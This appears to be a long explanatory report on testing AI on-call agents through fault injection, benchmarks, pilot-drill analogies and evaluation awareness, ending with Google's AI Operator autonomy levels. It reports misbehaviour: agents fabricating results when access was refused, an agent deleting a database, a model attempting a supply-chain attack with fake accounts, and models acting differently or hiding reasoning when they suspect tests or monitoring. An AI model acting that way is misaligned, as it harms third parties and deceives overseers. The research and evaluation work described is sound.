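Models have improved quickly on SREGym-Lite, a smaller and easier selection from SREGym that its developers maintain with a public leaderboard. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that their company's agent achieved end-to-end success on all 17 faults with GPT-6 Astra, and again with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5, the earliest model in their comparison, scored 45.1% in Claude Code. The company sells the agent and ran the test itself, but another company's agent also has a perfect score on the public leaderboard with GPT-6 Astra.

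If an agent handles all 17 faults, we can rule out a failure rate above 16% with 95% confidence, but only for faults like these. Some of the faults may also be easy to recognize. Su and colleagues tested a diagnosis program that uses no agent. Ordinary code collects evidence from the system, and a model called Jev picks the likely cause from a list of options, so the program can't correctly diagnose an incident whose cause isn't on the list. On an earlier version of SREGym-Lite with 21 faults, 76% of the program's diagnoses passed, and each took about 15 seconds.

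GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on SREGym-Lite and 65% on Incident-Arena within weeks of each other. The two results are not strictly comparable because the agent software differed, but Incident-Arena's stricter checks and larger applications probably account for much of the gap. Rachleff and colleagues themselves write that in production, with old systems and huge amounts of telemetry, agents still stop at the first plausible root cause until an engineer tells them to keep investigating. Their remedy is a second agent that reviews the first agent's reasoning and looks for evidence that agent dismissed.

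## Netflix's chaos engineering, applied to an agent's tools

An on-call agent can observe and change a system only through its tools, the programs it calls to fetch logs, read settings or run commands. SREGym puts faults in the system that the agent repairs, but the tools can fail too. A command may time out, or a monitoring query may return an hour-old reading that looks current. Researchers who test agents on these tool faults have borrowed from chaos engineering, a method Netflix developed to test its video streaming service by deliberately causing faults under controlled conditions.

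### From random shutdowns to controlled experiments

Netflix started with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down random servers while customers are using the service. It ran only during working hours, when engineers were available to respond. The shutdowns gave engineers a reason to write services that survive the loss of a server, and by the time *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) described the practice, all of Netflix's engineers routinely wrote them that way. The company went on to create larger faults, making requests between services fail and rehearsing the loss of a whole Amazon cloud region once a month.

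Basiri and colleagues at Netflix set out rules for turning such disruptions into experiments. Engineers first choose a measure of normal service, which at Netflix is the number of customers who start a video each second. This number follows a predictable curve over the day and falls when customers can't watch. Engineers then predict that the number will stay normal despite a particular fault, and try to disprove the prediction.

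Netflix's example is the bookmark service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, videos should still play, but from the beginning. To test this, engineers split a small percentage of users into two groups and make every bookmark request fail for one of them. They expect both groups to start videos at about the same rate. A difference would reveal a weakness while affecting only a few customers. The engineers also watch more detailed measurements, such as processor load, and can stop the test early if those look bad.

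The faults should be realistic, such as crashed servers, slow replies or a surge in traffic. Netflix prefers to inject them into the production system because a test copy never reproduces everything. When it can't cause the real event, it imitates the effects. For example, it can't switch off an Amazon region, so it redirects traffic as if the region had gone down. The experiments have to run repeatedly because Netflix's engineers change code and settings hundreds of times a day, so an old result may no longer hold.

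Limiting how much of the system an experiment affects is harder with an agent. If testers feed it a false reading about one customer, it may respond with a command that affects every customer. Experiments on an agent's tools are therefore safer in a copy of the system, or with an agent that can propose commands but not run them.

### Working back from a good outcome

If 100 services can each work or fail, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰. Random fault injection will rarely find a failure that requires several particular faults at once. Experts can guess where to look, but only in the parts of the system they know.

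In *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) describe a more efficient search, lineage-driven fault injection, which they adapted for Netflix. It starts from a good outcome and works backward to what made it possible. A system tolerates faults because it has more than one way to produce a good outcome, so only faults that block every way can do harm.

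Suppose a customer successfully loads a list of videos:

1. A trace of the request shows that the answer came through the playlist service and its cache, a store of recent answers.
2. Engineers make the cache fail. The request still succeeds, and the new trace shows that the playlist service read from a database instead.
3. To stop the request, faults must now block both routes. The smallest candidates are the playlist service alone, or the cache and the database together.
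4. Engineers test these candidates, add any further route that appears, and continue until the request fails or no candidates remain.

In general, let W₁, W₂, … be the known ways of producing the outcome, each a set of components. A set of faults F is worth testing only if

F ∩ Wᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i,

which means that F disables at least one component in each way. In slides about the work, Alvaro and Andrus report that 200 experiments on about 100 services found 11 critical bugs.

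Defining a good outcome was difficult. Some requests returned the success code "200 OK" even though the customer saw an error, so Alvaro and colleagues judged outcomes by reports from customers' devices instead. Some injected faults also broke the reporting, so the team counted a missing report as a failure.

Testers could use the same search on an agent. They would take an incident the agent diagnosed correctly, list the tool results the diagnosis depended on, and corrupt those results one at a time and then together. An agent that relied on a single log would fail when that log was corrupted, while one that had also checked the release history might notice a contradiction. The search can find new combinations of known faults, but not faults in components that never appear in the traces.

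### When a call succeeds but the data is wrong

Ordinary software handles an error as its programmers specified, whereas an agent reads a tool's reply and decides what to do. A plausible but wrong reply can therefore do more harm than an obvious error.

*AgentCheck* (2026) tested agents by intercepting their tool calls and altering the replies. It ran five agents ten times on each of 12 types of fault. When a tool failed to execute properly, the agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 of the ten runs, depending on the type of fault, but they passed only 4.2 to 5.2 when the tool returned poor data. One agent, which used a DeepSeek model, passed 29 of its 40 runs with poor data, while none of the others passed more than 19.

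*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) mostly tests faults that are easy to notice. It has 20 tasks, such as booking a meeting or the cheapest flight, and a program checks the final state of the calendar or booking system. With about one tool call in six failing, agents completed 98.75% of tasks when all the faults were timeouts and 93.75% when the tools refused calls because too many had arrived. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so one run failed with timeouts and five failed with refused calls. That difference is too small to show which fault is worse.

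Gupta also found that a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that reviews its own mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. The gap of 14 percentage points has a margin of error of about 17, so it barely supports the conclusion that simpler agents are more robust. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old. The benchmark's most prominent result, a fall in success from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the tasks, not from faults.

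AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes a larger test, with five agent systems, four language models and 65 fault configurations. The faults were in the replies from the agent's language model rather than from its tools. Replies cut short did more damage than server errors and timeouts. Agents noticed the errors and tried again, but they often passed along a shortened reply as if it were complete. Shortened replies were also the hardest fault to trace afterwards, and attempts at diagnosis identified them correctly only 4.3% of the time.

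MapCoder, which passes work through a fixed series of steps, lost an average of 46 to 49 percentage points on a coding test across the faults, depending on the model. Three other systems lost 15 to 25. AgentChaos concludes that an agent's design determines its robustness and that the systems rank in the same order with every model. Its figures support this only for MapCoder, which always came last. Another system, EvoMAC, lost the least of the four with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but the second most with each of the other models.

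Missing data can similarly go unnoticed in teams of agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 20.7% of failures gave no immediate sign of a problem. The figure rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing, because the rest was still readable. Teams in which every agent depended on the one before it completed about 3% of tasks under such faults, while flat teams completed 53%. The flat teams did better mainly when the missing evidence could still reach the agent that needed it by another path. Lineage-driven fault injection looks for this same redundancy.

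### A retry after a lost reply

Suppose data centers A and B each receive 1,000 requests a second and can handle 1,500. A develops a fault, so an on-call agent sends a command to move 400 requests a second from A to B. The control system does so, and B now receives 1,400, but the confirmation gets lost. After a minute without a reply, the agent concludes that the command failed and sends it again. B now receives 1,800 requests a second and becomes overloaded.

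The retry would have been right if the first command had never arrived. To the agent, the two situations look identical.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested such retries on different versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions. Xu replayed actions that two language models had proposed for 24 invented cases, let each action take effect, and then dropped or delayed the reply. In three simple versions of the software, the retry repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials.

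Whether an action took effect twice depended on its type. In each simple version, all 32 trials that added an alert to a list added it twice. All 34 that updated a ticket repeated the update, which may be harmless because the ticket can end up with the same content. None of the 34 that moved a case to its next stage had a second effect, because the target system first checked that the case was still at the earlier stage. A similar check would have prevented the overload at B. If the agent had asked to move 400 requests only if A was still receiving 1,000, the control system would have refused the second command.

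Xu's most complete version gave each action a unique key, and the target system ignored a second request with the same key. This makes an action idempotent, meaning that requesting it twice has the same effect as requesting it once. This version repeated no action in 100 trials. After a failure, it also checked the target's records to find out what had happened. When Xu kept the keys but switched off that check, there were still no duplicates, but the outcome remained uncertain in all 100 trials on Linux. With the check on, the software resolved the outcome in all 100. In the example, the agent would have to look up the current traffic at A and B before doing anything else.

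Because of the protection, the complete version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest. It also did not mark an action as finished until it had saved a record of it, so faults in saving records left 75 of 100 actions unresolved.

The trials ran without a language model, so they don't show how often an agent would choose to retry. An operator could find out by dropping replies from an agent's tools and counting how often the agent checks the system before repeating a command.

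### The same error, delivered differently

The software around a model also determines how an error appears in the conversation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested how much this matters, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Some errors were temporary, so the model should repeat the call. Others required the model to correct the call. The rest were permanent, so the model should stop and tell the user.

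An error normally appears as the tool's result. When temporary errors appeared there, five of the first six models tested retried the call in at most 37% of cases. When the software instead removed the failed call from the conversation and put the same error in a note within the user's message, those five models almost always acted correctly.

Removing the failed call made Llama models less likely to stop after permanent errors. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of permanent errors when they appeared as ordinary tool results. When a note replaced the failed call, the model stopped after only 2%, even though the note advised it to tell the user what had happened. When the failed call stayed and the same note followed in a new message, the model stopped every time.

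Woo and colleagues built this last arrangement into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet. Part of the gain came from the added advice on what to do, which reduced the model's need to diagnose the error.

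They then gave a coding agent tasks that required data from a service that refused access. The agent made up the results in 5 of 12 runs without the new arrangement, and reported the problem in all 12 runs with it. Twelve runs are too few to establish a rate, but refused access is an important fault to test. The PocketOS agent was also dealing with a credential problem when it deleted the database.

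A test result therefore applies to a model together with the software that reports errors to it. An agent tested in one framework and deployed in another may respond differently to the same fault. The note for a temporary error, which advises that repeating the call should succeed, can also cause harm. If the reply was lost, the call may already have taken effect, and repeating it could duplicate the action. Woo and colleagues warn against giving this advice for writes or payments unless something prevents duplicates.

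### Faults from 1,774 tool repositories

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based their mix of faults on problems that developers had reported. They collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools and used GPT-4o to sort them by the type and duration of the failure.

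In the resulting mix, 71% of faults are explicit error messages, 19% are wrong or malformed data, and 10% are delays or missing replies. About 91% are permanent, so the tool keeps failing until somebody repairs it. A program between the agent and its tools injects faults in these proportions.

Iannillo and colleagues ran 25 tasks three times each with every combination of two models, three agent frameworks and three conditions, or 1,350 runs in total. One condition injected faults, and the other two were controls. Faults reduced the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished more than 90% of their tasks, so most of the loss came from worse answers. Some of the loss was probably unavoidable, because a permanent fault can block access to necessary data.

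Some agents also earned high scores by ignoring their tools. One did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. No faults occurred in 12% of the runs meant to include them, often because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs raises the average loss from 60% to 67%.

The two models were versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Under faults, the smaller model finished 95.6% of tasks and the larger one 91.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The main comparison was how much of its normal score each model kept. The smaller model kept an estimated one percentage point or so more, but the larger one could plausibly have kept anywhere from 39 points less to 37 points more than the smaller one. The agents kept only about 40% on average, so the data are compatible with the larger model keeping almost twice as much.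 Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude a modest effect in either direction. The study's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is therefore too strong if it means that size makes no difference.

The framework seemed to matter more, but this evidence is also weak. Agents built with LangChain lost the least, but the framework that lost the most also encountered 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain, so it may have faced a harder test. Zhou and colleagues found a clearer effect in teams of agents, where switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19% to 27% of failed tasks, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%.

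### How well injected faults represent real ones

Long before anyone tested agents this way, software engineers asked whether injected faults resemble the ones that cause trouble in use. A fault reaches production only if it gets past the developers' tests, so a realistic injected fault should get past them too. Natella and Cotroneo (2013) checked this in more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems (*On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*). Regression tests, which check that a change has broken nothing, consistently caught up to 72% of the injected faults. In an earlier study of a database system, *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2010), the share was 15%, so it varies greatly between systems.

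These experiments did not involve AI agents, but the same problem could distort an agent's score. Suppose an agent handles 95% of obvious faults and 60% of elusive ones. If 72% of the faults in a test are obvious, it scores 85%. If only elusive faults reach production, its success rate there will be 60%.

Natella and Cotroneo's remedy is to filter out the unrealistic faults automatically, but filtering can't add the real faults that a tool can't produce. In *On the Emulation of Software Faults by Software Fault Injection*, Madeira, Costa and Vieira (2000) compared real software faults with those one injection tool could create, and found that the tool could not imitate about 44% of the real faults.

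Operators can use past incidents to correct the mix of faults in a test. If half of an operator's incidents involve expired credentials but only a tenth of the test does, the operator can change the mix or give those results more weight. This works only if the records are a fair sample. Developers are more likely to report persistent, reproducible faults, so Iannillo and colleagues call their mix a "stress profile" and don't present it as a forecast of how often tools fail. Quietly wrong data is probably also underreported, since a user has to notice it first. Reweighting can't correct for underreported faults if the test contains very few of them, and only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred in Iannillo and colleagues' experiment were temporary or intermittent.

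Calibrating tests to past incidents can't give weight to a type of incident that has never happened. Common practice makes this gap worse. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering, notes that sources on choosing realistic events emphasize the most frequent ones.

Basiri and colleagues recommend learning from past outages, but they would also test any event that engineers think could disrupt the service. For an agent, testers could make each of its tools in turn return stale, incomplete or contradictory data, even if nobody has reported such a fault. They would need to keep these results separate from the calibrated score, because nobody knows how often the faults will occur. The agent may also behave differently if it recognizes the test.

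## Airline pilots and AI models: whether drills predict real responses

Airlines have used simulators for decades to train pilots for emergencies that most will never face. Two experiments with airline pilots suggest that good performance in a drill predicts little if the pilots know what the drill contains. Developers of AI models have a related problem, because recent models often identify their situation as a possible test.

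### Pilots who knew what was coming

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a 2013 study in which Steve Casner, a NASA research psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots. The study used three emergencies that airline pilots have to practice regularly: an aerodynamic stall (a loss of lift), wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure during takeoff. The pilots faced each emergency both in the form they knew from training and in a less predictable form, closer to how it might arise on an ordinary flight.

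The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way to emergencies presented in the familiar form, but when the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that routine drills give pilots plenty of practice in carrying out a response, but little in recognizing an emergency and choosing how to respond.

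The pilots knew they were in a simulator both times, so awareness of the test can't explain the difference. The drills differed in how much the pilots knew about what would happen in the next few minutes. The study did not observe the pilots in real emergencies, so it shows only that performance in one kind of drill poorly predicts performance in another, more realistic kind.

### Practice with less warning

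In a later experiment in the Netherlands, researchers tried to make training less predictable. Twenty airline pilots practiced in a simulator that behaved like a light twin-engine propeller plane. They flew 14 short runs, about half an hour in all, and in each run either an engine or the rudder failed.

Ten of the pilots knew beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and they flew nearly the same run several times in a row. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and got the explanation after the first run of each pair. For them, the researchers also varied the wind and the timing and side of the failure, and kept switching between kinds of failure.

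Both groups then took off from an airport they had not used before. The right engine slowly lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. A plane with uneven thrust can become impossible to control at low speed, so the pilots had to find a way to land that they had never practiced, such as keeping the speed high. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three in that group had added power as they were losing control, which made things worse.

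If the training made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 180 experiments. With ten pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The test came soon after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

The varied group had taken longer to identify the rudder failures during practice, so an airline that compared the two methods by their practice scores might have chosen the wrong one.

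The benefit also seems to have been narrow. In another surprise test, the airspeed indicator read too low, a fault unrelated to the practice runs, and the two groups did about equally well. With such small groups, the test could have missed a modest difference, but the result fits the idea that varied practice taught the pilots more about uneven thrust than about handling surprises in general. An operator training an agent therefore has reason to hold out whole families of faults for testing, as well as to vary the faults within each family.

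### Running the pilot experiment on an agent

Much of what makes emergencies hard for pilots has no obvious counterpart in a language model. Pilots get startled and tired, and half an hour of practice can change how they fly. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a test. Casner's comparison is therefore easier to run on an agent than on people. Testers can present the same fault to fresh copies of the agent as both a familiar drill and a surprise, as often as they like, without earlier runs affecting later ones.

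A test could present a fault, such as a disk filled with logs, in two forms. In the predictable form, an alert identifies the disk a minute after it fills. In the unpredictable form, the agent gets a message four hours later that some customers can't pay, and an unrelated software release has gone out in the meantime. The fault and the remedy are the same in both, so the difference between the agent's success rates measures how much it relies on the test's usual format.

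*ORCA-Bench*, a diagnosis benchmark by Gong, Choi and colleagues, varies its incidents in a similar way. It uses a running online shop made of 19 small services, which produced more than 50 gigabytes of telemetry in six days. The 1,079 tasks differ in how precise the first report is, how long the problem goes unnoticed and how many faults are present. Some tasks contain no fault, to test whether the agent invents one.

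At medium difficulty, the best of five leading models found every root cause in 25.3% of incidents. On the hardest tasks, which started from reports as vague as "users are reporting site issues", the best score was 10%. The harder tasks may also differ in other ways, so vagueness may not explain the whole drop. Still, an operator who tests an agent only on alerts that name the broken component will probably overestimate how well it handles a customer's complaint.

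The experiment on varied training is harder to apply to AI models. The explanation offered for its result is that changing irrelevant details helps trainees learn which details matter. This could also be true of models in training, but an experiment on twenty pilots is not evidence that it is, so it needs testing on models.

### How often models suspect a test

Pilots know when they are in a simulator, but a model has to infer that it is in a test from clues such as an implausibly tidy set of files or a conveniently placed opportunity to misbehave. A model's recognition that it is probably in a test is called evaluation awareness.

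In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The system card, a document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, includes an audit of the model's behavior in many automatically generated conversations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the audit's results for Mythos 5.2. The model scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

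To produce these scores, an automated investigator examines the model's internal activity and its text, and a judge then rates the transcript. A score of 6 or more means the judge found internal evidence linking the model's suspicion of a test to something it chose to do. The 43% therefore excludes transcripts in which the model suspected a test but the judge saw no such link. It also doesn't show what the model would have done without the suspicion. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether awareness makes the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

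Anthropic still rates the risk from misaligned behavior as low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation of its evidence that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the UK government, tests many models before release. In December 2026 it warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), also notes this result.

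The 96% and the 43% measure different things. AISI's figure includes cases where a model considers the possibility of a test and dismisses it, but Anthropic's may not. Other published figures use other definitions. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing so. Because the definitions differ, these figures don't show a rise from 29% to 96%.

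### Whether the suspicion changes anything

A model can recognize a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. In the document that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to act as if the consequences may be real, though Claude may point out that a situation looks like a test. If a model follows this advice, its test results would still be valid even if it suspected a test every time.

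How much awareness distorts a test depends on two things: how often the model is suspicious, and how differently it acts when it is. If s is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, the rate of some harmful action is

rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious).

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes data in 1 of 1,000 runs when it suspects a test and in 10 of 1,000 when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the measured rate will be about 1.4 in 1,000. If it suspects a test in only 1% of real incidents, the rate in use will be about 9.9 in 1,000, seven times as high. If it had been suspicious in only 16% of test runs, the measured rate would have been about 8.6 in 1,000, close enough to the rate in use for most purposes. If the agent deleted data equally often whether or not it suspected a test, its suspicion would not affect the measured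 rate.

Looking only at runs without suspicion would leave testers with little evidence. At a suspicion rate of 96%, a test with 1,000 runs would contain only 40 of them. If all 40 went well, testers could rule out only failure rates above about 7%. Those runs would probably also be atypical, because the model may have been unsuspicious when the scenario was dull and offered little chance to do harm.

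A better experiment keeps the scenario fixed and changes only whether the model identifies it as a test. Testers can remove clues that reveal the test, or tell the model that it is being tested. They can also suppress the internal activity associated with identifying a test, though this may disrupt the model in other ways. Other researchers shift a model's activity in a similar way to make rare outputs common.

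In a similar test, OpenAI told agents that a monitoring program was watching, and they wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning, 凤凰网科技 reports. The result does not show that believing they were watched changed what the agents did. Agents can also expect monitoring in ordinary work as well as in tests.

### An agent that mistook real people for a simulation

Evaluators usually worry that a model behaves well because it suspects a test, but a model can also take harmful actions during one. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that other people would install, which is known as a supply-chain attack. The targets were real and unrelated to the evaluation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a developer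 into approving the code.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people, which suggests that it was not making an honest mistake. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

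A false belief that nothing was real therefore can't be the whole explanation, though a direct question may prompt a model to consider something it had not considered during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems clearly right for an on-call agent, because a production system can contain many things that look artificial, such as test accounts, placeholder names and copied databases. An agent that is careful only when it believes the data is real could do great damage the first time it mistakes real data for fake.

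XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5, but disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of tests. An experiment that changes only the clues that a scenario is a test could help distinguish the two explanations, because an improvement due to training should remain when those clues are removed.

### Diagnostic skill and misconduct

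Suspicion of being tested can distort the results of misconduct tests, since a model may refrain from a harmful action only because it thinks someone is checking. This is less of a problem when testing diagnosis, because an agent that doesn't know how to find a faulty disk won't find one by realizing that it is in a test.

Models do notice tests of skill. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports findings from a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words. The technique revealed unspoken signs that models suspected a test in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, compared with less than 1% of normal use. If suspicion distorted measures of skill as much as measures of misconduct, coding scores would be less reliable than safety results.

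Correctly guessing what a skill test contains can distort its result, and such guesses helped the pilots in Casner's familiar drills. An agent that expects a benchmark can assume that someone has planted a fault, that the fault is recent and that the available telemetry is enough to find it. None of this is certain in a real incident. Assuming a planted fault can also lower a score, as when an agent on SREGym blamed a network-testing tool that nobody had used. ORCA-Bench's tasks without a fault are a useful check, because an agent that assumes there is one will get them wrong.

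Repair is somewhere in between because it takes both skill and caution. An agent that believes the system is a disposable copy has less reason to take a backup or ask before it restarts a database. A test of repairs should therefore record whether the agent took needless risks as well as whether it restored service.

### Rates in tests and rates in use

The most direct way to check whether a test predicts real behavior is to measure the same behavior before and after release. The figures for unspoken suspicion of being tested are one such comparison, and they differ at least sixteenfold between safety tests and normal use. They measure suspicion rather than actions, but they show that models can often distinguish safety tests from normal use.

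Developers can make tests harder to tell apart from real use by building them from records of it. Some scenarios in Anthropic's audits start from copies of its internal code and of real user sessions, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview. The model under test takes over partway through. An operator could do the same with a recorded incident by restoring a copy of the system from just before the engineers' first command and letting the agent continue from there.

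Such a test has the same biases as the sessions it is built from. Anthropic chose some of the sessions because they had led to worrying behavior. This is a good way to find problems, but the rate of misbehavior in those sessions will overstate the rate in ordinary use unless testers reweight them. The first half of each session may also contain decisions by an older model that the new one might never have made.

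Checking the test's prediction after release takes many incidents. If the test predicts a harmful action in one incident per 1,000, an operator needs about 10,000 real incidents to measure the actual rate to within roughly 30%. A small firm will never have that many, though Microsoft might. The operator would also have to use the test's definition of harm and detect harmful actions as reliably as the test did. Otherwise, a low rate might only mean that harmful actions went undetected.

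### Injected incidents and recorded ones

Testing on recorded incidents avoids the question of whether a planted fault is realistic. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) has 750 multiple-choice questions based on 63 incidents at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. The questions are about 142 sets of measurements that Datadog's engineers shared with one another while handling the incidents. The easiest questions ask whether a graph shows an anomaly. Others ask when it began or how large it was, and the hardest ask how the anomalies in two graphs are related.

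OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 62.7% of the questions correctly, the best result for an existing model. Two Datadog researchers with expertise in monitoring scored 72.7% on a quarter of the questions, and two without that expertise scored 69.7%. Random guessing would score 24.5%. The models tested are now old, and a comparison with four people is rough.

The people and the models made different mistakes. GPT-5 correctly answered 11 of the 23 shared questions that both experts got wrong. A perfect judge choosing between an expert's answer and a model's would have been right 87.2% of the time. No such judge exists, but the figure is a reason to show the on-call engineer an agent's diagnosis even if the agent is weaker than the engineer.

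Real data has its own distortions. Engineers seldom share a graph during an incident unless something in it looks wrong, so nearly all the graphs contain an anomaly. On the easiest questions, a program that always picked the most common answer would have scored 84.7%, while GPT-5 scored 82.0%. The engineers had also done part of the work already by finding the graphs they shared, whereas an agent starting from an alert has to find the right graph among thousands.

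Xie and colleagues also trained a model on 12,000 synthetic examples, made by inserting anomalies into random noise. After this stage alone, the model scored close to zero on the real incidents, mostly because it reasoned at length and never gave a final answer. It reached 48.4% after training on a small set of questions from other real incidents, and 63.9% after further training with reinforcement learning. Skipping either or both of the earlier stages made the reinforcement learning much slower. The synthetic examples may therefore have been useful preparation, but they could not replace a few hundred real ones.

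ORCA-Bench's agents have to search a whole system for injected faults, but it is a demonstration system. Traversal, the company behind the benchmark, sells an agent for the same work. It argues that real performance is probably even lower than the scores suggest, because real systems are larger and their code is private. That is plausible, but another of its reasons, that the benchmark's agents start without any knowledge of the system's history, could mean that real performance is higher, since an operator could give its agent years of past incidents. Removing access to source code lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points.

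The scores of 62.7% on real incidents and 25.3% on injected ones do not show that real incidents are easier, because the two benchmarks use different tasks. One offers a choice of answers about a graph, and the other requires an agent to find every root cause unaided. Neither benchmark scores the same agent on both kinds of incident.

A matched comparison would start with recorded incidents and recreate each fault in a copy of the system. The agent would get the same first alert and tools for the recording and the recreation, and the same grader would judge its diagnoses. Repairs would be harder to match, because the agent's commands can't change what happens in a recording.

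Suppose an operator did this with 60 incidents, and the agent diagnosed 40 correctly in both versions, 10 in neither, 8 only in the synthetic version and 2 only in the recorded one. It would score 80% on synthetic incidents and 70% on real ones. The gap depends only on the 10 incidents with different results, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Sixty pairs, about as many incidents as ARFBench has, would therefore be too few to establish a ten-point gap.

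The same 60 pairs would be more informative about which incidents the agent gets wrong. The agent failed the recorded version of 10 of the 12 incidents it had failed in synthetic form (83%), but only 8 of the 48 it had passed (17%). An operator with results like these could treat a synthetic failure as a warning about that kind of incident, even without knowing how far off the average score was.

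## Google's AI Operator: limiting an agent to incidents it has been tested on

Google uses an agent called AI Operator as a first responder to alerts from its live systems. The agent acts alone only in minor incidents, and only in scenarios where it has matched the work of human experts often enough in tests on past incidents. Those tests cannot include an unseen incident, so Google's approach is safe only if something detects that the incident is new, or if the limits on the agent's actions work even when it isn't detected as new.

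### Five levels of autonomy

Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels:

- L0: people do everything.
- L1: software monitors the system and investigates, and a person decides what to do and does it.
- L2: the agent can also carry out a mitigation, but only after a person approves it.
- L3: the agent carries out limited actions without approval in specific, well-defined scenarios. People still handle novel situations that need several steps.
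- L4: the agent manages a whole incident, including trying other remedies and undoing any that make things worse.

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. It hands an incident to an engineer if it can't find the cause or if the situation falls outside its safe operating limits.

Agents start at L2 and move up for particular scenarios after a sustained, "statistically significant" record of success. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no threshold. If Google wanted 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than one in 100 incidents of a given kind, the agent would need to handle about 300 of them without a failure, by the rule of three. That would take ten months if the incident happened daily and 25 years if it happened monthly. Strictly requiring such a record would therefore give the agent autonomy in common incidents and leave rare ones to people,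 which seems right. L4 is harder to justify this way because it is meant especially for incidents that no simple playbook covers, and success in familiar scenarios is weak evidence about those.

### Nightly tests

Every night, Google tests the agent on a changing set of recent real incidents. A language model grades the agent's reasoning and use of tools against records of how experts handled them. Ordinary code grades the proposed mitigation, which has to match the correct one exactly. For example, "Roll back the release" fails unless the agent names the right program and version. This check would presumably also reject a remedy that differed from the expert's but would have worked.

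The score can be no more reliable than the labels that define the right answer, and Google sorts these labels into three grades. Programs generate Bronze labels using rules of thumb. They also generate Silver labels, but Google calibrates the confidence of these against Gold labels, which human experts have verified. To get more Gold labels, Google regularly uses stratified sampling to select a varied set of incidents for experts to review.

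In an invented example, 95% of incidents are routine and 5% are unusual. A random sample of 200 would include only about ten unusual ones. With stratified sampling, experts could review 100 of each instead. If the agent was right in 96 of the routine incidents and 60 of the unusual ones, its overall accuracy would be 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 60% = 94.2%, and the experts would also know that its accuracy on unusual incidents was only 60%. But they can only review incidents that have already happened.

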